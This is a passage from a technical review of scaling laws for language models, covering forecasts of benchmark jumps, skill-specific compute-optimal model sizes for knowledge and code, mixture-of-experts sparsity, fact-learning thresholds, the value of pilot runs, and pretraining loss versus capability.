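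*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the histories of public models. The network extends a model's accuracy curve using its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families outside its training data. An average error of this size can still include a missed jump. If 65 forecasts were off by 1.4 points and one by 40, the mean would also be about 2.

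The tests in most of these studies are easy by current standards. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that researchers hadn't tried the earlier task-based scaling laws on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. These are closer to the abilities that developers of large models now want to forecast.

### Do domains improve at different rates?

The forecasting results hint at differences between domains but can't establish them. Snell and colleagues could predict performance on exam questions and school mathematics across a larger gap in scale than performance on grammar or everyday knowledge, and Hu and colleagues forecast code better than emoji puzzles. With only one or two tests per domain, these differences could come from the tests' format or number of questions.

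Held and colleagues compared domains more directly, using the same models and budgets for all of them. They took the ratio of the loss in one domain to the loss in another and fitted

G(C) = γ C^Δβ

where C is compute. If Δβ is negative, the first domain improves faster than the second. They divided MMLU into four groups and compared each with science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The table shows how much worse each group was than STEM at the smallest and largest budgets.

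| Training text | Humanities, including law | Social sciences | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile (openly licensed text) | 29% → within 5% | 16% → within 5% | 19% → within 5% |
| DCLM (filtered web pages) | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → 0% |
| Nemotron-CC (web pages and synthetic text) | 21% → 4% | 9% → 0% | 8% → 0% |

With Nemotron-CC, the loss on STEM fell 36%, from 2.45 to 1.56 bits per byte, and the fitted loss on the humanities fell 49%, from 3.16 to 1.61. The faster improvement in the humanities agrees with Anderson's idea that scale affects law more than mathematics, but the improvement was smooth. The remaining gap in the humanities also depended on the training text, and at the same compute it was three times as large with DCLM as with Nemotron-CC.

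Held and colleagues describe the groups as converging towards equal performance, but a power law doesn't require them to stop there. If the two Nemotron-CC trends continued, the humanities would overtake STEM at about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, only twice the largest budget in the study. The data can't show whether the order would reverse or the power laws would stop holding.

The compute budgets are also far too small to test Anderson's comparison. At 20 tokens per parameter, training an 8-billion-parameter model takes 77 times the compute of the largest run here. Law is only part of the humanities group, and mathematics is only part of STEM, so the group averages could hide a sudden change in either subject.

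Gaps between domains don't always close with scale. Models improved on written English from every country tested, but the gap with US English narrowed for Canada, hardly changed for Singapore and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. Models improved faster on English from countries that had more English speakers online when researchers collected the texts (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84). Models trained on Common Pile were worse at Singaporean English than Nigerian English until about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and better after that, so a developer who ranked the two from small pilots would have got the order wrong for larger models.

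Held and colleagues then varied model size and training tokens separately. Increasing model size changed the performance gaps between countries, while adding tokens improved performance for all countries about equally. If this also holds for law and mathematics, pilot runs that differ only in training length would not show how model size changes performance in one domain relative to the other. The result also fits the theory that models learn rare material only once they have spare capacity.

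### When a domain changes beyond the largest pilot

Suppose a developer has pilots of up to 8 billion parameters and plans a model with 70 billion. Unknown to the developer, legal reasoning reorganises at 30 billion parameters and the model's legal test scores jump. (If only the geometry changed and the scores didn't, none of these forecasts would be wrong.)

A two-stage forecast based on average loss would predict that loss almost correctly but badly mispredict performance on law. Using a separate loss for legal text would help only if that loss had already started to bend in the pilot runs. Otherwise, the developer would extend a smooth trend past the jump and discover the error after training. A relative scaling law would fail in the same way, because a steady ratio between law and mathematics up to 8 billion parameters would not reveal a break at 30 billion.

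A developer who knew the loss threshold from an earlier model trained on the same data could use it to predict the jump. But if the reorganisation depended on model size itself, a small model trained for a long time could reach the threshold without gaining the ability. Equal loss would then not mean equal ability in law, and the developer could check for this by comparing pilot models of different sizes at the same loss.

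Fine-tuning has the best chance of revealing a jump that no model has yet made, but these pilots are too small. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes 14 times the compute of an 8-billion-parameter one, and Snell and colleagues predicted jumps at most 4.3 times ahead in compute. The developer would need a pilot with at least 14.5 billion parameters, and possibly over 20 billion if the lead for law were as short as for grammar or everyday knowledge.

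If the pilots occasionally produced a correct legal answer, counting these rare successes could show the developer earlier that the forecast was too low, but not by how much. The sign would be a success rate that rose faster than the straight line. Counting would not help if the new ability came from a circuit that contributed almost nothing in the pilots, as in the example with two circuits.

Public models are the only evidence beyond the developer's own pilots. If other model families had already passed 30 billion parameters, the jump would appear in their legal scores, provided someone tested law separately. It might not appear in three general skill factors, because a change in one domain could fall within the 3% of variation they leave out. Other families use different data, so their jump might come at a different size.

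If all these forecasts failed, the only possible warning left would be an internal precursor like the one Howe found for copying, and it could appear only during the 70-billion-parameter run.

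## Equal-compute experiments: the best model size differs by skill

Domains can complicate a training plan even when they all improve smoothly. If factual recall gains more from extra parameters and programming gains more from extra text, no single model size is best for both. Roberts and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same training compute, compared their loss on each skill separately, and found that the best size differed between skills. Ignoring the differences they measured would waste only a few per cent of a training budget, but experiments on pure code and on mixture-of-experts models found larger differences.

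### A separate valley for each skill

Roberts and colleagues chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing a model's size at a given budget also fixes its number of training tokens. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to a test and fitted a parabola at each budget:

loss = a(ln N)² + b ln N + c

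The lowest point, at ln N = −b/(2a), is the best model size for that test and budget. A power law fitted to these lowest points describes how the best size grows with compute. They also tried a single formula for all budgets, like that of Hoffmann and colleagues, but it fitted the test results poorly, probably because the tests are small and noisy.

The 19 test sets cover two skills, knowledge and code. The knowledge sets include trivia questions, some MMLU subjects, and SQuAD, a reading test given without its passages so that models had to answer from memory. The code sets involve writing functions, completing code in larger projects, and writing software tests. Code also stands in for reasoning, which is harder to define. Roberts and colleagues formed their hypothesis on nine of the sets and checked it on the other ten.

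The best model was larger than the general optimum for every knowledge set, and smaller, with more training tokens, for every code set. The ten held-out sets showed the same pattern, but they are not fully independent of the first nine. The held-out knowledge sets are other parts of the same four collections, and two of the held-out code sets contain the original Python problems that were translated into other programming languages to make two of the first nine.

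Jurisprudence and international law count as knowledge in this division, but the selection excludes MMLU's professional law questions, along with other subjects that require reasoning or are hard to classify. The results therefore suggest that remembering legal facts benefits from more parameters, but they don't cover applying a rule to a new case.

### Share of the data or the skill itself

About 58% of the training text was rich in facts and 20% contained code, so knowledge might have favoured larger models simply because the data contained more of it. To test this, Roberts and colleagues made nine more mixtures, with knowledge between 22% and 85% or code between 11% and more than 80%, and trained 16 models on each. They had enough compute for this only at the smallest budget, where 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of 224 million parameters.

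As a skill's share of the data rose, its best model size rose too. This trend was clear for code but less clear for knowledge, which is harder to label because facts are scattered through many kinds of text. Adding code data also reduced the loss on code more than moving up to the next compute budget did.

But when knowledge and code had equal shares of the training data, the best model size was still larger for knowledge, and it rose faster as knowledge's share increased. Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' theory that every unrelated fact uses some of the model's capacity, whereas a rule of syntax applies to millions of lines.

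The two skills had the same best model size when the mixture contained about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge (2.7 times on the held-out sets). Developers have little reason to choose that ratio just so that one model size suits both skills. As the share of code rose, the loss on web pages rose steadily and the loss on code fell steadily, with no unusual change at that ratio.

### What a 30% error in model size costs

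Developers normally choose the best model size by measuring loss on a validation set. Roberts and colleagues compared three such sets: FineWeb, a collection of web pages; FineWeb-Edu, its educational subset; and The Stack, a collection of code. Loss on both web collections rose and fell with loss on knowledge questions, and loss on The Stack with loss on code tests. A developer who uses one of these sets to choose a model size is therefore optimising that size for the corresponding skill.

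At the smallest budget, the best model size differed by more than 30% between validation sets on the usual mixture. Across all the mixtures, the difference reached almost 50%. At the three largest budgets it was smaller but still above 10%.

With compute fixed, making a model 30% larger means dividing its training tokens by 1.3, which leaves 23% fewer. At the smallest budget, a model with 224 million parameters and 4.5 billion tokens would become one with 291 million parameters and 3.4 billion tokens. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough idea of the cost. If a model is r times the best size, the share of compute wasted is approximately

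(α + β)/2 × (ln r)²

where α and β are the exponents for parameters and tokens, about 0.34 and 0.28. "Wasted" means that a model of the best size could have reached the same loss without that compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter, starting from 20 | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 9% fewer | 16.5 | 0.3% |
| 30% more | 23% fewer | 11.8 | 2% |
| 50% more | 33% fewer | 8.9 | 5% |

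The waste is small because the bottom of an IsoFLOP curve is nearly flat. If two skills have best sizes 30% apart, a model sized halfway between them wastes only about half a per cent of the compute for each skill. The exponents describe average loss, so the figures for a single skill could be somewhat higher or lower. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the curve may be less flat when measured by accuracy, since a small change in loss can produce a large change in score, but they didn't test this.

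Roberts and colleagues didn't examine hidden states, and their results don't require a reorganisation. A gradual difference in how loss responds to parameters and tokens is enough to change the best model size for a given compute budget. The results support Anderson's practical claim that one average curve can give the wrong model size for a particular domain, but they don't support the proposed cause.

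### Larger differences in pure code

Experiments on code alone found a much bigger departure from the usual ratio. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and used them to predict the best split at about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. They then trained three models with that much compute to check the prediction:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Loss on code |
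|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 (predicted best) | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

The loss at 20 tokens per parameter is only 1.2% higher than at 150, but even a small difference in loss can take a lot of compute to make up. Luo and colleagues fitted two formulas to the 117 runs. The simpler one, which has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues', implies that a model of the best size could have matched the loss at 20 tokens per parameter with about a third less compute. That figure is rough because it depends on the formula's estimate that most of the loss on code is irreducible. The other formula fitted the runs better and includes no irreducible loss. Even so, a saving of about that size would make skill-specific planning worthwhile.

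The ratio of 150 is hard to reconcile with the mixture experiments of Roberts and colleagues, in which raising the share of code favoured larger models. By that trend, models trained only on code should need the least extra data. Luo and colleagues think code needs so many tokens because it is repetitive, so a model has to read a lot of it to see anything new. They also measured loss on a company's private code, whereas Roberts and colleagues measured it on the answers to test problems. The best ratio for code may therefore depend on which code the developer cares about.

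The best model size can also depend on the programming language. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 models, each on a single language. Python gained more than Rust from both parameters and data, and its best ratio of tokens to parameters was higher. Roberts and colleagues had also found that Python tests favour data more than tests in several languages do, and suspected that the other languages were too rare in their training text. Rarity can't explain the difference between Python and Rust in Yang and Guo's study, because each model was trained on only one language and all languages had the same token budgets.

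Luo and colleagues also found a case where a small pilot would lead to the wrong mixture for a larger model. They repeated all 117 runs with ordinary text added to the code. According to the fitted curves, a mixture with 30% ordinary text improved a 32-million-parameter model's loss on code up to nearly 300 code tokens per parameter. At 940 million parameters, pure code was better at every ratio of code tokens to parameters. The comparison holds the number of code tokens constant, so the larger model did worse with the added text despite training on the same amount of code.

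### Uncertainty in the general optimum

A difference between skills is useful for planning only if the developer knows the general optimum well enough to adjust it. Roberts and colleagues took the general optimum from Meta's published fit for Llama 3, which uses fitted parabolas. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can be biased even when the data contain no noise. An IsoFLOP curve is not exactly a parabola, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola misses the true optimum unless parameters and tokens have equal exponents. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, the error is about 4% if the models range from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size, and 0.3% if they range from half to twice the best size.

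Errors can be much larger in practice. Czech and colleagues refitted the Llama 3 data and found that Meta's method overestimates the best number of tokens by about 60% at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the budget of the largest Llama 3 model. This would waste 6.5% of the compute, close to the 7% that the approximation above gives.

If the Llama 3 fit also overestimates the optimal number of tokens at smaller budgets, its model sizes there are too small, and this is part of why the best model size for knowledge appears larger than the baseline. The comparison between knowledge and code is more reliable because Roberts and colleagues measured both in the same way.

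Researchers also disagree about how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with scale. Luo and colleagues found that it rises with compute for code. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that it stayed at 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for two web collections, regardless of the data selection method. *Skaling* (2026) found that it falls. In that paper's extrapolation to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, which implies a model of about 94 billion parameters. The paper's own formula gives 20 to 40, which implies 290 to 410 billion parameters for the same compute.

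A correction of 10% to 30% for one skill is minor next to this. It is also uncertain at that scale, because the largest Llama 3 model had a compute budget more than 12,000 times the largest budget that Roberts and colleagues tested. The gap between their validation sets shrank as compute grew and could be negligible in a frontier run.

### Estimates from public models

Statistical estimates from public models reach larger scales without any new training runs. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, used the scores of 30 model families on 12 benchmarks. They assume that a few hidden skills determine all the scores, and that each skill depends on parameters N and tokens D:

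skill = f + b₁ ln N + b₂ ln D + b₃ (ln N)(ln D)

Of the coefficients, only the constant f differs between families. It represents how efficiently each family turns compute into skill. An S-shaped curve converts skills into benchmark scores. The best split for a skill is the N and D that maximise it while keeping 6ND equal to the budget.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 285 models and added estimates of uncertainty. Two of its lead researchers had also worked on *Sloth*. The table shows both sets of results at similar budgets.

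| Study and budget | Skill | Best parameters | Best tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia Polo and colleagues, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | Reasoning | 31 billion | 0.18 trillion |
| | Knowledge | 0.37 billion | 15 trillion |
| | Following instructions | 0.72 billion | 7.8 trillion |
| Cai and colleagues, 6.4 × 10²² FLOP | Mathematics | 0.71 billion | 15 trillion |
| | Common sense | 71 billion | 0.15 trillion |
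| | Logic and language puzzles | 71 billion | 0.15 trillion |
| | Following instructions | 2.1 billion | 5.1 trillion |

The two studies contradict each other on mathematics and common sense. Maia Polo and colleagues' reasoning skill, which includes mathematics, favours parameters, while Cai and colleagues found that mathematics favours tokens. HellaSwag, Cai and colleagues' main test of common sense, is part of Maia Polo and colleagues' knowledge skill, and the two studies also disagree on whether it favours parameters or tokens. Cai and colleagues write that their results agree with those of Roberts and colleagues, but that is true only if the logic puzzles count as knowledge, and Cai and colleagues describe the puzzles as a test of logical deduction.

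Most of these splits are also far too extreme to use. At 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 23 billion parameters and 460 billion tokens. The estimated best split is about 21,000 tokens per parameter for mathematics and two for common sense.

The extremes come from the formula. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, each doubling of parameters lowers the loss by less than the doubling before it, and the same goes for tokens, so the best split lies somewhere in the middle. Here, if b₃ is close to zero, each doubling of parameters or tokens always adds the same amount of skill. The method then puts everything into whichever has the larger coefficient until it reaches a limit. More exactly, a best split in the middle requires b₃ to be positive and

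ln(D/N) = (b₂ − b₁)/b₃

With parameters (N) in billions and tokens (D) in trillions, Cai and colleagues' coefficients for following instructions give ln(D/N) = 0.87, or about 2,400 tokens per parameter. Their coefficients for mathematics give about 500 million tokens per parameter, so the answer in the table is the upper limit on tokens.

Both studies limit model size and training tokens to stay within the range of existing models. Maia Polo and colleagues stop at 72 billion parameters and Cai and colleagues at 180 billion, and both stop at 15 trillion tokens. At the largest budget in each study, every skill has the same best split because the budget is just enough to reach both limits.

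A small error in a coefficient can also reverse the recommendation. For the logic puzzles, Cai and colleagues estimated coefficients of 0.656 for parameters and 0.445 for tokens, with standard errors of 0.107 and 0.154. If those errors are independent, the difference is 0.21 with a standard error of 0.19, which is only weak evidence that the parameter coefficient is larger. The differences for mathematics and common sense both exceed three standard errors.

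The two studies may disagree on mathematics because they treat model families differently. *Sloth* fits a separate constant to each family, so it estimates the effect of token count only from families whose models were trained on different numbers of tokens. Cai and colleagues treat the constants as random and unrelated to model size or token count, so differences between families also influence their estimate. Newer families are usually trained on more tokens and probably on better mathematical data. The later method's estimate of the effect of token count could therefore include improvement that came from data quality.

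Both methods are better at predicting scores. Cai and colleagues held out some models, and nearly all of those models' scores fell inside the 95% prediction intervals. But the held-out models had ordinary combinations of size and data, so the test can't show whether a model with 0.7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would be good at mathematics.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The equal-compute experiments above used dense models, but many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few of the small networks called experts. Adding experts raises the total number of parameters without changing the number of active parameters or the compute per token.

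In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) compared how adding experts affects recall and mathematics. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, training loss fell and results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag kept improving, but results on school mathematics improved at first and then got worse. The mathematics results were best at around 20 tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens.

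The reversal appeared only in models with many active parameters; in models with few, extra experts helped in mathematics too. Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern for Python problems after training on a different data mixture. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics scores, as did taking the most common of 128 answers, but neither removed the reversal. The researchers suggest that adding experts makes more room for facts but trains each expert on fewer tokens, which gives it less training in reasoning.

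This is the result on skill-specific model size with the most serious consequences for forecasting. Du and colleagues found that dense models with equal training loss had about equal ability, and two-stage forecasts depend on a stable link between loss and ability. Here the loss fell while mathematics got worse, so a developer who chose the number of experts by loss would choose too many for mathematics. However, Nakamura and colleagues never varied the number of training tokens, and the best number of experts may be higher with more training text.

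Later work found a similar pattern at low compute. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), mixture-of-experts models with 0.3 billion active parameters beat a dense model with 1 billion at 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, both overall and on reasoning. Running the same layers several times for each token mainly improved reasoning. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that, as models use a smaller fraction of their experts, the best total parameter count rises and the best active count falls at every budget tested. Choosing a model size therefore means choosing the total and active parameter counts separately, and recall and reasoning can favour different values of each.

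### How developers expect to use the model

Developers train mainly small and medium-sized models past the compute-optimal ratio to make them cheaper to use. Czech and colleagues note that the largest models in a family are often still close to the optimum. Skill-specific optima therefore matter most for the largest models, where there is the least evidence.

Allowing repeated attempts at the same question favours small models even more. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* fits a scaling law to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters and gives each the same compute for answering. A model with N parameters uses about 2Nk operations per token to make k attempts, so a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the ten succeeds 65%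 of the time. Over eight tasks, including factual recall and arithmetic, the best models were much smaller than those chosen by the usual rule and were trained on far more data. Their advantage persisted after fine-tuning.

For factual recall, this effect is opposite to the result of Roberts and colleagues, and probably stronger. But the calculation counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which helps users only if they can tell which attempt that is. A programmer can run tests on each attempt, but a lawyer with ten different answers to a legal question has no comparable check, so the case for a small model that makes many attempts is weaker in law than in code.

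## Planning a training run when some domains have thresholds

A developer planning a large run has to choose the model's size, the data mixture and the pilot runs, and decide how much compute to reserve for reinforcement learning and for answering users' questions. If every domain improved smoothly, small errors in these choices would do little harm. Making a model 30% too large, for example, wastes about 2% of the compute under the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues.

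A developer who needs a domain with a threshold should choose a model somewhat larger than the best estimate of the threshold size. A model slightly too small will learn almost nothing of the domain, however long it trains, while one slightly larger than necessary will still learn it and waste a little compute.

That advice conflicts with the current practice of training small models for a long time. Training a dense model with 7.1 billion parameters on the now typical 1,040 tokens per parameter takes as much compute as training a 51-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter. The exponents of Gu and colleagues imply that the larger model has room for facts 10 to 13 times rarer. But it would train on only a seventh as much text, so some of those facts might appear too rarely for it to learn them. The small model is cheaper to run and may be just as good on common material, but it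 is a poor choice for a domain where rare material matters most, such as case law, unless it can look that material up.

### A larger model or fewer facts

Suppose a model with 410 million parameters starts to learn a set of facts when they make up 40% of its training tokens, roughly as Gu and colleagues observed. The developer can't spare that much of the mixture for one set of facts and wants to use only 10%.

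In the capacity theory, the threshold size grows as (1/r)^(1/(α+1)), where r is the facts' share of the tokens and α describes how fast the loss on web text falls with model size. Cutting r to a quarter multiplies the threshold size by 4^(1/(α+1)). This factor is 2.9 with the predicted exponent, α + 1 = 1.283, and 3.3 with the measured one, 1.152, so the developer needs 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the size, so the run takes roughly 9 to 11 times the compute.

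This estimate is too low if the threshold is 40%. The short formula ignores the growth of web text from 60% to 90% of the mixture, which makes capacity spent on web text more valuable. The full condition depends on r/(1 − r), which falls sixfold, so the model must be 4.0 to 4.7 times larger and needs 16 to 22 times the compute. However, Gu and colleagues tested shares of 30% and 40% but none in between. If learning starts just above 30%, the full condition again gives a model 2.9 to 3.2 times larger. The plausible range is therefore about 8 to 22 times the compute. The true figure could be higher, because the threshold fell less between their 70- and 410-million-parameter models than the theory predicts.

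Alternatively, the developer can keep the 410-million-parameter model and drop some of the facts. With a quarter of the facts at a 10% share, each fact appears as often as it did when the full set had a 40% share, so by the short formula the model should start to learn them with no extra compute. By the full condition, the developer can keep only a sixth. The choice is between a quarter of the facts with the original compute and all of them with about ten times as much. If only the facts mattered, dropping some would be the better choice. But the larger model would also improve at everything else, so a developer who wants those improvements shouldn't attribute all the extra compute to the facts.

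### Subsampling and compact rewriting

Gu and colleagues tested the second option with biographies of 1.28 million invented people. Raising the biographies' share of the mixture to 30% left the 410-million-parameter model's recall near zero, while its average score on five general tests fell by 2.09% and its loss on web text rose by 0.05. They then held the share at 20% and kept the biographies of only a random selection of the people.

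| People kept | Accuracy | Facts learned, as a share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 (100%) | near zero | near zero |
| 800,000 (62.5%) | near zero | near zero |
| 720,000 (56.25%) | 39.81% | 71% |
| 640,000 (50%) | 37.46% | 75% |
| 320,000 (25%) | 23.53% | 94% |

The accuracy rises with the number of people kept, so it must be measured over all 1.28 million, including those the model never read about. The last column divides this accuracy by the share of people kept. When a quarter of the people were kept, the model learned nearly everything in its training text.

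Keeping 720,000 people gives the highest accuracy, but this is right next to the threshold, and keeping another 80,000 loses almost all of that accuracy. A developer who can't locate the threshold precisely would do better to keep half, which lowers accuracy by 2.4 percentage points but leaves a margin for error.

The same remedy worked on real biographies. Gu and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles about 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each, and continued training a partly trained 410-million-parameter model on a mixture of these and general text. They stopped a run if the loss on the general text rose by 0.05. With the biographies at 20% of the mixture, the run stopped after 20 billion of the planned 32 billion tokens, and the model had learned little about the people. With the biographies at 10% and half of the people removed, the model learned four times as many facts as with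 everyone included.

Compact rewriting did better and kept every person in the data. Gu and colleagues condensed each biography into a short line giving the person's name, birth date and occupation, then added these lines while keeping the biographies' total share at 10%. Each line uses about a tenth as many tokens as the full biography, so adding lines worth 10% of the original tokens roughly doubles how often each fact appears. The model learned four times as many facts with lines added at 10%, and 20 times as many at 30%.

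At 30%, each fact appears about three times as often. Under the threshold formula, this has the same effect as making the model 2.4 to 2.6 times larger, which would take about six times the compute. Rewriting text usually takes much less compute than that. The 20-fold gain starts from a low base, though, and the short lines help only with the details they include. A line giving a court case's name, year and outcome might help a model recall the case, but it leaves out the reasoning a lawyer would want to apply to other cases.

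If a model is too small to learn every fact, the developer can also choose which facts it learns. Users ask about some cases, drugs or people far more often than others, so the developer could keep those in the training text and leave the rest to a search tool.

### When a small pilot picks the wrong data

Small pilot runs can lead a developer to reject data that a larger model would learn. A developer who tested the invented biographies at a 10% share, and only on a 70-million-parameter model, would find no benefit to justify displacing web text, although somewhat larger models learned most of the biographies. Gu and colleagues conclude that a small model's score on a small domain may be of little or no use for predicting how a larger model will do.

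Pilots can also favour data that a larger model is better off without. In Luo and colleagues' code experiments, adding ordinary text helped a very small model but not a much larger one. In both cases the pilot was accurate about the small model, and the error was assuming that the ranking would hold at a larger size.

The accurate loss forecasts in *InfoLaw* suggest that small pilot runs are more dependable for domains that improve gradually. A developer can therefore use them to choose the broad proportions of web text, code and books, but needs a different test for a small, dense dataset that may have a threshold.

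Training methods raise the same difficulty, because some bring little or no benefit in small runs and a large benefit in big ones. In a hypothetical example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that researchers have to test such a method at many scales. One comparison is enough only if they already know that the method's benefit is constant.

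For a dense dataset, the threshold formula suggests that a pilot works better if the dataset shrinks along with the model. The threshold share is proportional to S/M^(α+1), where S is the number of facts and M is the model's size. A pilot with a tenth of the parameters should therefore be as close to its threshold as the full model if the dataset keeps the same share of the mixture but contains only one in every 14 to 19 facts. A pilot with the full dataset would be far below its threshold, so it would be uninformative.

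Gu and colleagues didn't test this recipe. If the threshold falls more slowly with size than the formula predicts, as results from their two main models suggest, the shrunken dataset will be too easy and the pilot will overestimate how well the larger model will learn. A developer can check for this by running pilots at two model sizes and seeing whether both models start to learn at the same share.

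Such tests are practical because they use much less compute than the main run. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model with a tenth of the parameters takes 1% of the compute to train. Trying four shares with three seeds each would take 12% of the main run's compute, and halving the pilots' size would reduce that to 3%.

### What pilot runs are worth

Whether pilots are worth their cost depends on how accurate they are and on what the developer would do without them. As an illustration, a training run costs 100 and is worth 200 if the model crosses a threshold and nothing otherwise. The developer puts the chance of success at 0.4, and a set of pilots costs 10.

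Without pilots, the run loses 20 on average, because 0.4 × 200 − 100 = −20. The developer therefore declines and ends with zero. Pilots can improve on that by finding the cases in which the run would succeed. Let h be the hit rate, which is the chance of a positive pilot when the full run would succeed, and f the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of a positive pilot when it would fail. If the developer runs the model only after a positive pilot, the average value is

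0.4 × h × 100 − 0.6 × f × 100 − 10

| Pilots | Chance that the run goes ahead | Chance of success if it does | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40% | 100% | 30 |
| 80% hits, 20% false alarms | 44% | 73% | 10 |
| 60% hits, 30% false alarms | 42% | 57% | −4 |

A positive result from even the least accurate pilots raises the chance of success above 50%, the run's break-even point, so a developer who already had the results would be right to act on them. But acting on them gains only 6 on average, less than the 10 the pilots cost. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, the hit rate would have to exceed 70% for the pilots to be worth running.

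The value of pilots also depends on the starting odds, and is highest when the developer is close to undecided. If the chance of success were 0.95, the developer would go ahead without pilots and expect to gain 90. Even perfect pilots would lower that to 85, because they would cost 10 and prevent a failed run only one time in 20.

A pilot cost of 10 may also be too low. Snell and colleagues could forecast a jump only from models trained with at least 23% to 53% of the compute at which it appeared, depending on the test. If the jump comes at the size of the planned run, a single pilot that can detect it costs at least 23. After subtracting that cost, perfect pilots would be worth at most 17, and pilots with an 80% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate would lose at least 3.

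Starting the run and watching for an early signal inside the model would not help much either. Howe's alarm for copying came after a median of 84% of the training the ability needed. If the ability were due at the end of the run, a developer who stopped when no alarm came would save 16 of the 100. Even with a perfect alarm, the average result would be a loss of about 10.

A general-purpose model is usually worth training whether or not it crosses a threshold in law, so a pilot that forecasts only success or failure in law won't change the developer's decision to train it. The pilot budget is better spent on choices that are still open, such as whether to include a legal dataset, how much of it to keep and whether to rewrite it.

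The hit and false-alarm rates are the hardest numbers to obtain. A developer can estimate them only by comparing earlier forecasts with the results of later runs, and nobody has published many such comparisons for a single domain. Recording every forecast, including those for abilities that never appeared, would take almost no effort and make later pilots more valuable.

### Does science need something other than scale?

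Anderson advised developers to look beyond parameter count for gains in science, arguing that scale leaves the geometry of scientific reasoning unchanged. That argument is weak, but the advice could be right for other reasons. Recent results partly support it, since changes in training methods and longer reasoning have brought large gains at almost constant pretraining loss, although better pretraining has helped too.

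Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied in December. The table gives some figures from his reply, taken from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The last column is Anthropic's index of general capability.

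| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces what led to good answers. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss, scored 10 points above GPT-4o but 12 below o3. Scale therefore helped, but less than reinforcement learning and longer reasoning together.

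The index covers general ability, so these figures don't show how much of the gain was in science. They also combine the effects of reinforcement learning and computation at use, because o1 and o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. According to oaoage, both companies measure loss on their own code. Loss on code mainly tracks coding ability, so a developer who wants to forecast ability in science or law should measure loss on text from that domain.

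The timing of progress also points to training methods. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running series of posts, compares capability trends at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If larger models or more compute across the industry had caused the change, one might expect both trends to steepen together. The different dates fit better with the companies adopting large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, though other changes at Anthropic could also explain its later date.

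Better pretraining has become important again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing that nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025, except GPT-4.5, came after pretraining. On his reading, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. According to Lorica, lower loss has come with advances in reasoning and mathematics.

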